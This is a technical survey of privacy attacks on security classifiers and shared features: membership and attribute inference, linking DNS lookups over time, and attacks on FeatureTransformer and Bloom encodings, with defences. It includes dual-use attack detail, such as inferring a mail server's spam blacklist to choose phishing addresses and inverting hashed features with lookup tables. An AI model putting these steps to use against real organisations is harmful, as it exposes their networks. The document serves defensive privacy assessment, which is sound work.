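The simplest attack uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record's correct label. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. Models tend to have lower losses on records they trained on, especially if they have overfitted, meaning they have learned details of individual training records that do not help with new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that classifies a record as a member if its loss is below the average training loss.

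In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise members, the records used to train the target model. The attacker first uses similar data to train shadow models that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so can label the shadow models' outputs as coming from members or non-members. The attack model learns the difference from these examples and then classifies the target's outputs. They showed that models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable, including models trained on hospital discharge records.

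A low loss can also mean that a record is simply easy to classify. Likelihood-ratio attacks correct for this by asking how a model would respond to the same record with and without having trained on it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, use the score

φ = ln p(correct label) − ln p(most likely wrong label).

The attacker trains some models with the record and others without it, then computes

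Λ = P(φ | trained with the record) / P(φ | trained without it),

where φ is now the target model's score. A large Λ suggests membership. The original attack used 256 shadow models, and Du and colleagues put the cost at around six days on a powerful graphics card for one common image benchmark. Their own attack trains ten models to copy the target's outputs and needs less than 5% of the computation.

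### Why false alarms matter more than accuracy

Rezaei and Liu (2020) argued in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that high false-alarm rates made the attacks of that time impractical, because most records an attacker might test are not in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate records are members. An attack that recognises 60% of members but also flags 40% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 60%, the average of its success rates on the two groups. It would flag 60 records correctly and 3,960 incorrectly. An attack that recognises only 1% of members, with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, would find about one member and probably flag no non-members.

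The second result would be more useful to an attacker, even though the balanced accuracy is only slightly above 50%. A data owner should therefore check what share of members an attack finds when it almost never mistakes a non-member for a member. On four image benchmarks, Du and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 53–75% for the simple loss attack, but it found 0.00% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Their own attack found 1.0–2.5%, or 1.3–8.5% if the attacker could train models on the records being tested. Most records still could not be identified confidently, but attacks have become better at finding those that can be since Rezaei and Liu's criticism.

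In experiments on images and shopping records, Khalil and colleagues found that the exposed records are often outliers, which differ from the rest of their class. In a DGA classifier, unusual device and server names could be outliers among the harmless names, so they might be exposed both to matching and to attacks on the model.

Preventing overfitting reduces the average risk and does not have to make a classifier less accurate. In the shopping experiment, moderate regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the attacker's advantage from 0.14 to 0.05 and raised accuracy on new records from 87.5% to 88.4%.

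### Results on security models

The most successful reported attack on a security classifier targeted vulnerability predictors, which judge whether source code contains a security flaw. In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (December 2025), Liao, Keung and colleagues tested three neural networks on 22,000 C and C++ functions. They trained a shadow model for each network and gave the attack different combinations of outputs. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member; guessing scores 0.5. The logits are the network's raw scores for "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" before it converts them to probabilities.

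| What the attacker uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.48–0.52 |
| Logits | 0.48–0.51 |
| Loss | 0.47–0.78 |
| Embedding and logits | 0.48–0.52 |
| Logits and loss | 0.99–1.00 |
| Embedding, logits and loss | 0.98–1.00 |

The jump from guessing to near-perfect success is suspicious. With two possible labels, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(z_wrong − z_right)),

where z_right and z_wrong are the logits of the correct and incorrect labels. Anyone who knows the logits and the correct label can calculate the loss, so adding it to the logits tells the attacker nothing except which label is correct. Liao and colleagues balanced the labels among members and non-members, so the label alone should not reveal membership. They suggest that weak signals become strong in combination, but do not explain why one label would make such a difference.

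Their loss values are also hard to reconcile with their description of all three networks as highly accurate. They report a median loss of 5.85 for one network's training records, which by the usual formula would mean that the network typically gave the correct label a probability of 0.3%. If the loss calculation treated members and non-members differently, the attack could have detected that error instead of a privacy leak. They do not report the share of members found at a very low false-positive rate. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence about vulnerability predictors and should not be applied to other security classifiers.

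A detector of forged identity cards was much harder to attack. *An Empirical Study of Black-Box Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Kwon, Woo and Koo, 2024) compared ten attacks on photographs of genuine and copied cards and on a standard image benchmark. Most did considerably worse on the cards. Kwon and colleagues' own attack reached an AUC of 0.70 on the benchmark but did not work on the cards. They suspect that the shadow models learned too many irrelevant details of the large photographs.

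*Membership Inference Via Backdooring In Image-Based Malware Classification* (Bhuiyan, 2024) tests an attack by a malware author who wants to know whether defenders have trained on a particular file. The attacker adds a pattern to images made from malware files and gets them into the training data labelled as harmless. If the finished detector responds differently to malware with the pattern, the attacker concludes that it trained on the planted files. The attack worked when these made up 1% of the training data, but a dataset with as many labelled files as EMBER would require 8,000 planted files. The result is weak evidence about attackers who know a record but cannot influence the training data.

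No published study appears to have measured that ordinary form of membership inference against a malware detector. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which proposes a privacy-conscious Android malware detector, mentions the risk but does not address it in the design. For intrusion detectors, *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* (2024) presents a defence called HierarchicalDP, and *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ayoubi, Blanc and colleagues, 2025) adds a privacy assessment to FREIDA, a tool for evaluating such detectors.

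More detailed figures exist for models that generate synthetic network traffic, which organisations could share in place of real traffic. *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data* (Chu, MacMillan and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three generators, each trained on 2,500 short traffic recordings. The attacker could inspect the generator's internal values and trained ten shadow models for each test.

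The attack recognised 90–98% of members and wrongly flagged 1–5% of non-members against NetSSM, which processes traffic as a sequence of bytes. It recognised 87–98% of members and wrongly flagged up to 20% of non-members against NetShare, which uses a table of packet features. It did no better than guessing against NetDiffusion, which converts traffic into images that are mostly one colour and so may give the generator little to memorise. Chu and colleagues consider the NetDiffusion result inconclusive.

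Even where the attack did well, the reliability of a positive result depends on how likely the recording was to be a member before the test. If only 1% of the recordings that an attacker tests are members, a positive result against NetSSM would be right between about 15% and 50% of the time across the six tests. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's success against NetSSM but not against the other two.

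### When confirming a record does harm

Confirming that a record was in the training data is harmful if it reveals something about a person or an organisation. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a model trained on patients with a particular disease, where confirming a patient's record reveals the diagnosis. For network data, Chu and colleagues cite a case in which a network operator finds out whether a competitor runs a specific application. A single address in a recording may also matter more than the recording's traffic as a whole. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) therefore tests separately for leaked identifiers, network properties and network layout.

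Confirming that a public record was in the training data usually reveals nothing new. DGArchive is a well-known source of malicious training names for DGA detectors, and EMBER publishes its files' hashes. The vulnerability predictors in Liao and colleagues' experiment were trained on public code collections, so even a perfect attack would not have exposed anyone. The same attack on a model trained with a company's private code could help someone confirm that a leaked function belongs to that company.

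Confirming that a dataset contains a particular malware file can cause harm. If attackers wrote the file for a single target, its presence in that target's data would show that the attack reached the target. The attackers could also learn that somebody had found their file, then replace it before defenders could trace the rest of the campaign.

Pooling offers some protection because a match in the combined data of 20 hospitals does not show which hospital contributed the record. This protection fails if the name contains a hospital's own domain. It also fails when only two hospitals take part, because each can remove its own records and attribute the rest to the other.

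## Test what the features reveal about people and networks

A recipient may be able to tell from the features that a hospital runs its own mail server, or which antivirus product it uses, even if they cannot reconstruct or confirm a single domain name. Data owners therefore have to decide which facts could do harm if revealed, then test whether the features predict those facts better than public information does.

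### Single features, combinations and whole batches

Some sensitive facts are themselves features. FANCI records whether a domain name contains an IP address, which makes many reverse lookups easy to pick out. In a network flow, the destination port usually identifies the service, so port 3389 suggests somebody used Windows Remote Desktop. The recipient can read these values without an attack model. The owner can go through the list of features and ask what an outsider could learn from each.

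Other facts emerge only from a combination of features. In *Closing the Blinds* (2017), traffic from smart-home devices clustered well by device using only the mean and standard deviation of its volume over several minutes. Neither number reveals much alone, but together they can show which devices somebody has at home. According to *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026), recent work has identified devices well from as little as one second of traffic. Operating systems also produce recognisable combinations of packet sizes, window sizes and time-to-live values, so *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* treats these features as sensitive.

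A recipient may be able to infer which software a network runs from a whole batch of vectors, even if no single vector is conclusive. Suppose a certain pattern appears in 2% of failed lookups on networks that run a program and 1% on networks that don't. One vector with the pattern only doubles the odds that the network runs the program. But in a batch of 10,000 independent failed lookups, the recipient would expect about 200 such vectors with the program and 100 without it, with standard deviations of 14 and 10. If the recipient knows the two rates from other networks, checking whether the count is above or below 150 would almost always give the right answer. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) also describes property inference as a choice between two possible proportions. If one of them is zero, the attacker is testing whether the property occurs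 in the data at all.

### Compare the predictor with a guess

To test for a fact that depends on a combination of features, the owner can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fact that would do harm if it became known, such as a machine's operating system.
2. Collect vectors from several networks, with the correct answer for each.
3. Train a predictor on the vectors from some of these networks.
4. Train a second predictor on public information alone, such as the organisation's industry and the market share of each operating system.
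5. Test both predictors on the remaining networks.

The test networks have to be separate from the training networks because a predictor might otherwise learn to recognise a network whose answers it was trained on. Each network provides at most a few examples of a fact about a whole batch, so an owner with data from three networks cannot run a reliable test for such a fact.

Suppose that the first predictor correctly says whether a machine runs Windows for 800 of 1,000 machines.

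| | Half of the machines run Windows | 80% run Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when always guessing "Windows" | 500 | 800 |
| Correct when using the features | 800 | 800 |
| Gain from the features | 300 | 0 |

An accuracy of 80% shows a leak only in the first case. If public information gives a better guess than the most common answer, the owner should use that guess as the baseline. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) describes how a weak baseline distorted a well-known 2014 study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The study's attack seemed to improve predictions of patients' attributes by 22%, but the improvement was only 3% when measured against the attack's results on patients outside the training data.

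Average accuracy can also hide a leak. In the second case above, the predictor might label 60 machines "not Windows" and be right about 30 of them, which would still give 800 correct answers overall. But if 19 of its 20 most confident "not Windows" labels were correct, those 19 machines would be exposed, and always guessing "Windows" would identify none of them. Francis and Wagner therefore measure how often an attack is right at different levels of confidence. In their tests on moderately anonymised data about people, this revealed a risk in over 25% of the attacks where the earlier method had shown none.

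The baseline also depends on what data the recipient already has. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested attacks on models trained with census and hospital data. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of four tests. The paper's own attack, which inspected the model's internal values, helped more when the attacker knew little about the population. When choosing the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, an attacker with 5,000 similar records correctly identified 64 with the model and 62 without it. An attacker with only 50 records correctly identified 50 with the model and 24 without it. Similarly, a partner university with millions of its own NXDs may learn less about general patterns from a shared batch than a new service provider would.

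### When a correct guess is a breach of privacy

Researchers disagree about whether guessing a fact about someone from a pattern in other people's data breaches that person's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that it does not. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. If the studies took place before he was born, they cannot have violated his privacy. To say otherwise, they argue, would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also takes the position that an inference is a breach only if including the person's own record caused it.

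Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a result, but it leaves patterns across many records intact, and an attacker can use those patterns to infer personal details. In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, Cormode (2010) used differentially private counts from survey data to build a classifier that predicted people's occupation, marital status and income. In some tests, the classifier was right up to 85% of the time on the predictions it was most confident about. In one test, it was about as accurate for people whose data had not gone into the counts as for those whose data had.

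This doesn't contradict the guarantee, but Cormode still calls it disclosure. He uses an older definition by the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which a release discloses a value if it lets somebody determine that value more accurately than before. He also points out that an attacker would never pay for a large genetic study but can use its published results for free.

The choice of baseline reflects this disagreement. Francis and Wagner give the baseline predictor all the original data except the target's record, so patterns in the population do not count as a leak. The public-information baseline does count them, and it better suits an organisation that wants to know what a recipient would learn from the shared features.

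The two sides would disagree about a hospital that shares nothing. Suppose 20 other hospitals pool their vectors, and a partner learns from them how to recognise an outdated program. If the partner later sees traffic from the hospital that shared nothing, it can use what it learned to check for the program there. Under the first view, the pooled data did not violate that hospital's privacy, but under Dalenius's definition they disclosed something about it. The dispute matters less for a hospital that shares its own batch. If the batch shows that the hospital runs the program, the inference comes from the hospital's own data, and both sides would have reason to call that a leak.

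### A traffic classifier that reveals its training data

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) showed that a trained traffic classifier can reveal facts about its training set as a whole. The classifier, a support vector machine, distinguished web traffic from DNS traffic using flow records without source and destination addresses. The attack tested whether the web traffic in the training set included visits to Google's search engine.

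They trained 70 such classifiers. For half of them, all the web traffic went to Google, and for the other half, none did. A support vector machine stores the training examples closest to the boundary between its two classes, called support vectors. Ateniese and colleagues labelled each support vector "Google" or "not Google" according to the classifier it came from, then trained a decision tree to predict the label. In their results table, the tree correctly labelled 5,098 of 5,291 support vectors, or 96%. Always guessing "not Google" would have been correct about 54% of the time.

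The result is relevant to sharing features because support vectors are feature vectors of individual training records, but it is less impressive than the 96% score suggests. The score counts support vectors, not classifiers, and the article does not say that all vectors from one classifier were kept together when the data was split for testing. If they were not, the tree could have learned to recognise individual classifiers. Some of the support vectors must also be DNS flows, which do not directly show visits to Google. The flow records seem to have kept the time and the router interface the traffic arrived on, and the tree could have used either to tell the classes apart. The training sets were also extreme, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could detect a small share of Google traffic in an ordinary mixture.

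In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) cites the Google example to argue that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because it reveals something about a dataset, not a particular person. He makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data describe only one or a few people, such as the owner of a smartphone. The exception should also cover a batch from a single organisation if the data owner wants to protect the organisation itself. Ateniese and colleagues were concerned with trade secrets, but an attacker planning an intrusion would also want to know what traffic a company has.

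### Encoders that learn more than their task

Embeddings can reveal facts that nobody trained the encoder to recognise. Song and Shmatikov (2019) call this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. Their attacker runs the encoder on examples labelled with a sensitive attribute, trains a second network to predict that attribute from the embeddings, and applies the second network to embeddings that someone else has shared. They tested the last layer before the output, where one might expect little beyond what the task needs.

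| What the encoder learned to predict | What the attacker predicted | Always guessing the most common answer | Using the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score of a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Patient's mortality risk | Which of nine age groups | 16.0% | 32.5% |

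Even when the encoder was trained on faces of only one race, the attacker could predict race from its embeddings with 61–62% accuracy.

None of these tests used security data, but the two on authors suggest that an encoder trained only to detect malicious emails may also preserve the sender's writing style. To exploit this, the recipient of the features would need other messages by the same senders. The attacker in these experiments had half as many labelled examples as the encoder's developers, which may be realistic for an email provider but not for most partners.

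The basic method has changed little since then. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) still describes attribute inference as training a classifier on embeddings, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes the same approach for the outputs that clients send in split learning.

In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) examined embeddings from four encoders trained on large amounts of network traffic without a specific task. They generated about 100 flows for each of several network configurations, then trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings to tell a changed configuration from the original. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Random guessing between two groups of equal size would score about 0.5.

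| What changed | YaTC | ET-BERT | netFound | NetMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the router manages its queue | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Other traffic on the same link | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| How the sender responds to congestion | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The netFound embeddings made it easy to detect how a router manages its queue, even though no packet includes this explicitly. Most of the other scores are near or below chance, so a data owner cannot assume that one traffic encoder leaks as much as another. Beltiukov and colleagues wanted to measure encoder quality and did not present this as a privacy attack. The traffic was also artificial, and a stronger classifier might have found more.

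### What failed lookups reveal

Holmes and colleagues do not consider reverse lookups and spam-filter queries sensitive. They add that such lookups probably come from misconfigured software rather than typing errors.

Nitz and Mandal count misconfiguration among the dangers, because an attacker could impersonate a defunct service that a device still tries to reach. They also note that some harmless programs, including security software for individual machines, generate domain names by algorithm. Looking up these names can reveal which product an organisation uses.

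Herrmann (2017) explains in *Das Internet-Adressbuch bedroht unsere Privatsphäre* that programs can often be identified when they check for updates, and that an attacker who knows which programs a target runs can prepare malware that gets past its virus scanner or firewall.

Some of this information survives in FANCI's features. For example, a mail server can check the sender address 203.0.113.4 against Spamhaus's blacklist by looking up 4.113.0.203.zen.spamhaus.org. If the address is not on the list, the lookup fails, so ordinary email produces many such NXDs. The feature vector does not contain the name Spamhaus. But using the derivation rules that Holmes and colleagues give, a recipient can work out that the queried name, excluding its public suffix, has eight digits, four vowels and seven other characters. The same query to another blacklist, bl.spamcop.net, would have two vowels instead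 of four. A recipient with a list of common blacklists could therefore often tell which one the server uses. Someone planning a phishing campaign could then choose a sending address that is not on it.

Holmes and colleagues are right that a spam query reveals little about what employees browse, but they are too optimistic about the network's security. Nitz and Mandal list the risks of disclosing domain names but do not measure how many of those risks remain with FANCI's vectors. An attacker can identify a blacklist from only a few counts but needs a defunct domain's exact name to register it.

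### Linking vectors over time

A recipient learns more if it can tell which vectors come from the same machine. Herrmann tested whether a DNS provider could follow people whose IP addresses change every day. His data came from five months of lookups at the University of Regensburg, where each user had a fixed address, so he could check the results. For each user and day, he recorded how often the user looked up each domain. He then used a type of classifier common in spam filters to match each day's activity with the next day's.

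In a two-month test with more than 3,800 students, the method linked sessions correctly 86% of the time, and for almost 14% of the students it linked every session correctly. With more than 12,000 users, it was right 76% of the time. Using only the 500 most popular domains lowered accuracy by just six percentage points, so people can be recognisable even without unusual interests.

FANCI's vectors could probably replace domain names in such an attack, because the same name has the same vector every day. Herrmann did not test this. The links might be less reliable, because failed lookups are only part of a person's DNS traffic.

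Repetition also helps the recipient interpret a vector. A vector that appears once may come from a typing error, while one that returns every hour was probably generated automatically. If the hourly vector disappears after several months, somebody may have updated the program or replaced the device. The recipient can make these inferences even if the organisation mixes the vectors from all its machines, as long as the recipient knows that successive batches come from the same organisation.

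Weak evidence also accumulates. Suppose each day's lookups multiply the odds that a network runs a certain program by 1.5. If the initial probability is 1%, one day raises it to only about 1.5%. Twenty days of independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raise the probability to about 97%. Lookups of different names by the same program may count as independent evidence, but repeats of the same lookup do not.

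The owner can test for linkage with two days of its own data. It groups the vectors by machine, removes the machines' identities from the second day, and measures how often a classifier matches each group to the right machine from the first day. With 500 machines, random guessing would be right about once in 500 attempts. If the owner plans to share repeated batches, it should run the attribute test on a month of data as well as on a single day, because thirty daily batches may reveal facts that one does not.

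## Alter the features before release

An owner whose tests reveal a leak can still share features after altering them. The owner can send fewer or coarser features, scramble them with a secret key or add random noise, or retrain an encoder to keep less of each record. The later options take more effort, and all of them usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so it makes sense to start by removing or coarsening details the classifier does not need.

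### Send fewer and coarser features

Removing a feature hides it only if the recipient cannot work it out from the others. FANCI's character diversity, for example, helps a recipient derive the number of characters in a name. Removing it would change little, because the recipient could still multiply the number of distinct characters by how often each occurs on average, and the vector includes both. For mail7.lab.example.de, this is 9 times 1.67, or 15. The owner should therefore drop related features together, then repeat the attacks on what remains.

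Rounding mainly weakens the matching attack, since more names share each vector. With a decision tree, some rounding doesn't reduce accuracy, because the tree only compares each feature with fixed thresholds. If no tree in a random forest has a threshold between lengths 16 and 20, a client can report every length in that range as 18 and get the same verdicts. The client must know the trained classifier's thresholds, so this suits a classification service better than joint training. A large forest may also have so many thresholds that few values can be rounded without changing the result.

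A client can also send different features for different records. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Personalized Privacy Auditing and Optimization at Test Time*, look for the smallest set of sensitive features that settles the verdict in each case. They call a set R of revealed features a core feature set if, for some verdict y,

Pr(f(x_R, X_U) = y) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f is the classifier, x_R contains the revealed values, X_U stands for the unknown values of the other features, and δ is the tolerated probability of error.

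Their example is a bank that approves a loan if

1.0 · job − 0.5 · location + 0.5 · income ≥ 0,

with every feature between −1 and 1. The bank already knows the job score. An applicant with a score of 1.0 gets the loan whatever the other two values are, because together they can subtract at most 1. An applicant with a score of −0.9 could still go either way. If that applicant reveals a location value of 1.0, the total cannot exceed −0.9, so the bank can refuse without learning the income.

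The algorithm collects one feature at a time. It selects the feature with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the verdict and stops when it has a core feature set. On some tasks, people had to reveal as little as 10% of their features for the same accuracy. On a credit card dataset, many people did not have to reveal any sensitive features, and most had to reveal no more than two.

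A detection service could use this method without giving clients its model. Each question depends only on earlier answers, so the provider learns nothing new about the record from the order of the questions. But every question adds a delay, and a dishonest provider could keep asking after the verdict was certain. The efficient version also assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which poorly describes yes-or-no features such as whether a domain name has a valid ending.

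Sending less data cannot hide information that the classifier relies on. For example, the number of digits in a domain name helps a recipient recognise a blacklist lookup, but it may also help the detector recognise a DGA.

### FeatureTransformer

FeatureTransformer, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2022, scrambles malware features so that contributors can release them as a public dataset. It is meant to hide sensitive strings while keeping the features of similar files similar enough for a classifier to use.

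For text, it cuts each string into short pieces, usually of four characters, and lists the pairs of neighbouring characters in each piece. The piece "http" contains ht, tt and tp. FeatureTransformer applies four hash functions to every pair and keeps the smallest result of each function:

sₖ = min Hₖ(d),

where the minimum is over all pairs d in the piece. It then takes the remainder after dividing each sₖ by 256, which gives four new characters. In the article's example, "http" becomes "#A{;". Two pieces that share a pair are more likely to share some of these minimums, so similar strings tend to remain similar.

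Numeric features can go through the same procedure as text, or FeatureTransformer can multiply the feature vector F by several random matrices m₁, …, m_R. It keeps the smallest result in each position,

F′ⱼ = minᵢ (F mᵢ)ⱼ,

and may again take the remainder after division by 256.

The random matrices and the salts (random text added before hashing) act as a key. Someone without the key can train and test models on the published dataset but cannot add files to it or use the models on new files. Chuang and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on transformed files and running it on other files transformed with different settings. Changing even one setting made detection much worse. This shows that the key controls who can use the classifier, but it does not show whether an outsider could reverse the features.

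The abstract reports accuracy losses of 2.56% and 1.48%. The 2.56% loss is the average for five tree-based classifiers on EMBER features, and the individual results range from a loss of 4.27 percentage points to a gain of 0.19. Two linear classifiers became more accurate, perhaps because the transformation made the classes easier to separate with a straight boundary.

The 1.48% figure is for neural networks that read the first 2 MB of each file. It presumably comes from a network that processed the bytes as a single sequence, because one that processed them as an image fell from 86.23% to 79.97%. An owner should therefore measure the loss on the classifier it plans to use. The transformation was especially bad for histograms, whose values depend on one another.

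Chuang and colleagues write that FeatureTransformer "guarantees no sensitive information leakage", but they did not try to reverse it. They argue that nothing leaks because many inputs have the same output. In a simulation with three-character pieces, however, 24% of all possible pieces had an output that no other piece shared. They also noticed that photographs of cats and dogs kept some of their original outlines after being transformed.

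Anyone with the key could attack each piece of text separately. A MAC address written as 12 hexadecimal digits has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible values, but each four-digit piece has only 65,536. An attacker could transform all 65,536 in well under a minute, store the results in a table, and look up the address's three pieces. Collisions might leave several candidates for some pieces, but the manufacturer's prefix would often narrow them down. All contributors to a dataset need its key, so FeatureTransformer offers them little protection from one another.

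Outsiders would have a harder task, but they could count repeated outputs and compare them with common function names, because the same piece always has the same output within a dataset. Until somebody tests such attacks, FeatureTransformer should not be the only protection for a file that contains victims' addresses.

### How Bloom encodings work

Bloom encodings come from record linkage, where organisations want to find which of their records describe the same person without exchanging names. They also work with domain names, and nobody has to decide in advance which properties of a domain name matter.

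An encoding begins as a row of l zeros. The client lists all substrings of q characters in the record and applies k hash functions to each. Every result selects a position, and the client changes the bit there to 1. In symbols,

B[i] = 1 if i = (h(Q) mod l) + 1

for at least one substring Q and one hash function h. All other bits stay 0.

With q = 2, university.edu has 13 character pairs. Two hash functions set at most 26 bits, fewer if some results coincide. The misspelling univresity.edu shares 10 of the 13 pairs, so most of its bits are the same. A neural network can use such similarities to learn which bit patterns are typical of DGA names.

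In the randomised version, the client keeps each bit with probability 1 − f and otherwise replaces it with 0 or 1, each equally likely. At f = 0.4, the client replaces 40% of the bits on average, but about half of the replacements match the original bit by chance, so about 20% of the bits are wrong.

Nitz and Mandal intend the method for a single organisation that uses an outside machine-learning service. The provider trains a model on the encodings without knowing how the organisation computed them, and may not know that they represent domain names. The provider cannot use the trained model on other names, because it cannot encode them.

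Keeping only the settings secret would give little protection, because the provider can find l by counting the bits, and q is usually 2 and k small. The hash functions themselves must be secret, for example by including a random key. If several hospitals pool their encodings, they all need the same functions, so any of them can run a matching attack on the others' data. To someone with the key, a Bloom encoding reveals more than a FANCI vector. For example, it can distinguish microsoft.com from mcirosfot.com, which share only half of their character pairs, while FANCI cannot.

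Nitz and Mandal tested DGA detection with a neural network trained on about 102,000 names, half of them malicious. They used two hash functions, encodings of 64 or 128 bits, and f = 0 or 0.4. Shorter encodings and random bits each lowered accuracy and recall, the share of malicious names that the detector finds. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, dropped noticeably only when the encodings were both short and randomised. Altering the features therefore mainly led to missed infections rather than extra false alarms.

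The encoding also seems to preserve accuracy on other kinds of data. In *Bloom Filter Encoding for Machine Learning*, Cartmell, Cardei and Cardei (2025) tested it on six datasets, including spam text messages, and reported accuracy similar to that of models trained on the original data.

### Pattern mining

A recipient without the key can try to learn it from the encodings. Some character pairs are more common, so the bits that represent one of these pairs are often 1 together. *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) reports that attackers have used such patterns to find frequent substrings in encoded personal data. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey, reports that attackers have also recovered surnames.

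Nitz and Mandal tried one of these attacks on 10,000 encoded domain names. The attacker had another 10,000 names from the same sources, with no overlap, and knew that q was 2. The attack first finds groups of bits that often occur together and assigns the most frequent group to the most frequent pair in the attacker's own names. It then splits the encodings by whether they contain that group and repeats the search in the subsets.

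In the second stage, the attacker splits its own names at the dots and looks for parts that could belong to each encoding. A part such as "example" becomes a candidate if it contains at least two pairs that the attacker believes are present and none that it believes are absent. The table shows the results. Its correlations come from a separate sample of 2,000 names and relate how often a pair occurs in the names to how often its bit pattern occurs in the encodings. The last three columns count encodings by the quality of their candidates.

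| Bits (l) | Randomness (f) | Correlation | Character pairs assigned | Some candidates correct | All candidates wrong | No candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 0.27 | 19 | 855 | 3,323 | 5,822 |
| 128 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.16 | 11 | 0 | 1,645 | 8,355 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 7 | 67 | 1,348 | 8,585 |

The attack never produced a set of candidates that were all correct. Even in the weakest setting, 128 bits without randomness, it found only 12 of the 38 bits that represent the 19 pairs. The 855 partly correct sets are less alarming than they sound, because on average only about a quarter of their candidates were right, and a correct candidate could be a common ending such as .de. Nitz and Mandal think the 67 partly correct sets for short, randomised encodings were due to luck.

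Much of the protection comes from collisions. FANCI's alphabet allows 1,521 character pairs, so each position in a 64-bit encoding represents about 48 of them. Shortening the encoding from 128 to 64 bits lowered the correlation more than adding random bits did. With 500 bits and five hash functions, the correlation was 0.77, and adding random bits reduced it only to 0.71.

Randomising bits has little effect because it damages nearly all patterns equally. At f = 0.4, a pair that sets two bits keeps both with probability 0.8², or 64%, so a pair that was twice as common as another before randomisation still has about twice as many intact patterns. Randomisation helps more when it creates false patterns, which happens more easily when each pattern has few bits. Nitz and Mandal recommend using at most three hash functions and encodings short enough to contain plenty of ones.

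### How far the result can be trusted

The attack used only the frequencies of character pairs, which are unusually hard to exploit in DGA data. Some of the most common pairs occur almost equally often, so the attacker cannot tell which bit pattern belongs to which pair. The original attack on names and addresses required frequencies to differ by at least 1%. For domain names, Nitz and Mandal had to lower this threshold to 0.01% because the attack otherwise stopped before finding anything.

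Half of the names in the experiment were malicious, and random DGA names probably made the frequencies more even. A hospital that contributes only harmless names would send a more repetitive set, with many common words and endings. URLs and emails may be even more repetitive. Nitz and Mandal advise anyone using other data to recheck the correlation, particularly because longer records may need different settings.

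They also excluded two kinds of attack that could matter in practice. Graph matching, which compares the similarities among encodings with those among known names, needs many names to occur in both sets. They considered this overlap less likely, but real networks do have names in common. The second, a pattern-mining attack, needs repeated records. Training sets may contain none, but a client that sends every failed lookup to a classification service will produce many.

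A provider might also know the names behind some encodings. If it emails the hospital, the hospital's mail server may look up the provider's address on a blacklist. The provider could predict the name used in that lookup and look for the encoding that arrives at the same moment. With enough such examples, it could work out which bits represent which pairs instead of inferring them from frequencies.

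In other respects, the experiment favored the attacker, who knew that the bits represented domain names and had similar names for comparison. A real provider might lack these advantages. The result is good evidence that a simple attack by an outsider without the key would fail, but it does not establish that the encodings are safe.

No published follow-up appears to have tested a stronger attack on DGA data. *On Collaboration and Automation in the Context of Threat Detection and Response* (Nitz, Akbari Gurabi and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an architecture for sharing threat data and coordinating responses between organisations. Lasse Nitz's dblp publication list, updated in February 2026, includes no later paper on Bloom encodings.

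### What the random bits guarantee

Random bits can provide differential privacy even against an attacker who has the key. No output may be more than e^ε times as likely for one record as for another, so a small epsilon (ε) gives strong protection by limiting how strongly the output can point to either record.

At f = 0.4, a bit that was 1 stays 1 with probability 0.8, and a bit that was 0 becomes 1 with probability 0.2. Seeing a 1 therefore makes the first possibility four times as likely as the second, so each bit in which two encodings differ contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, to epsilon. In general, if the original encodings differ in m bits,

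ε = m · ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2)).

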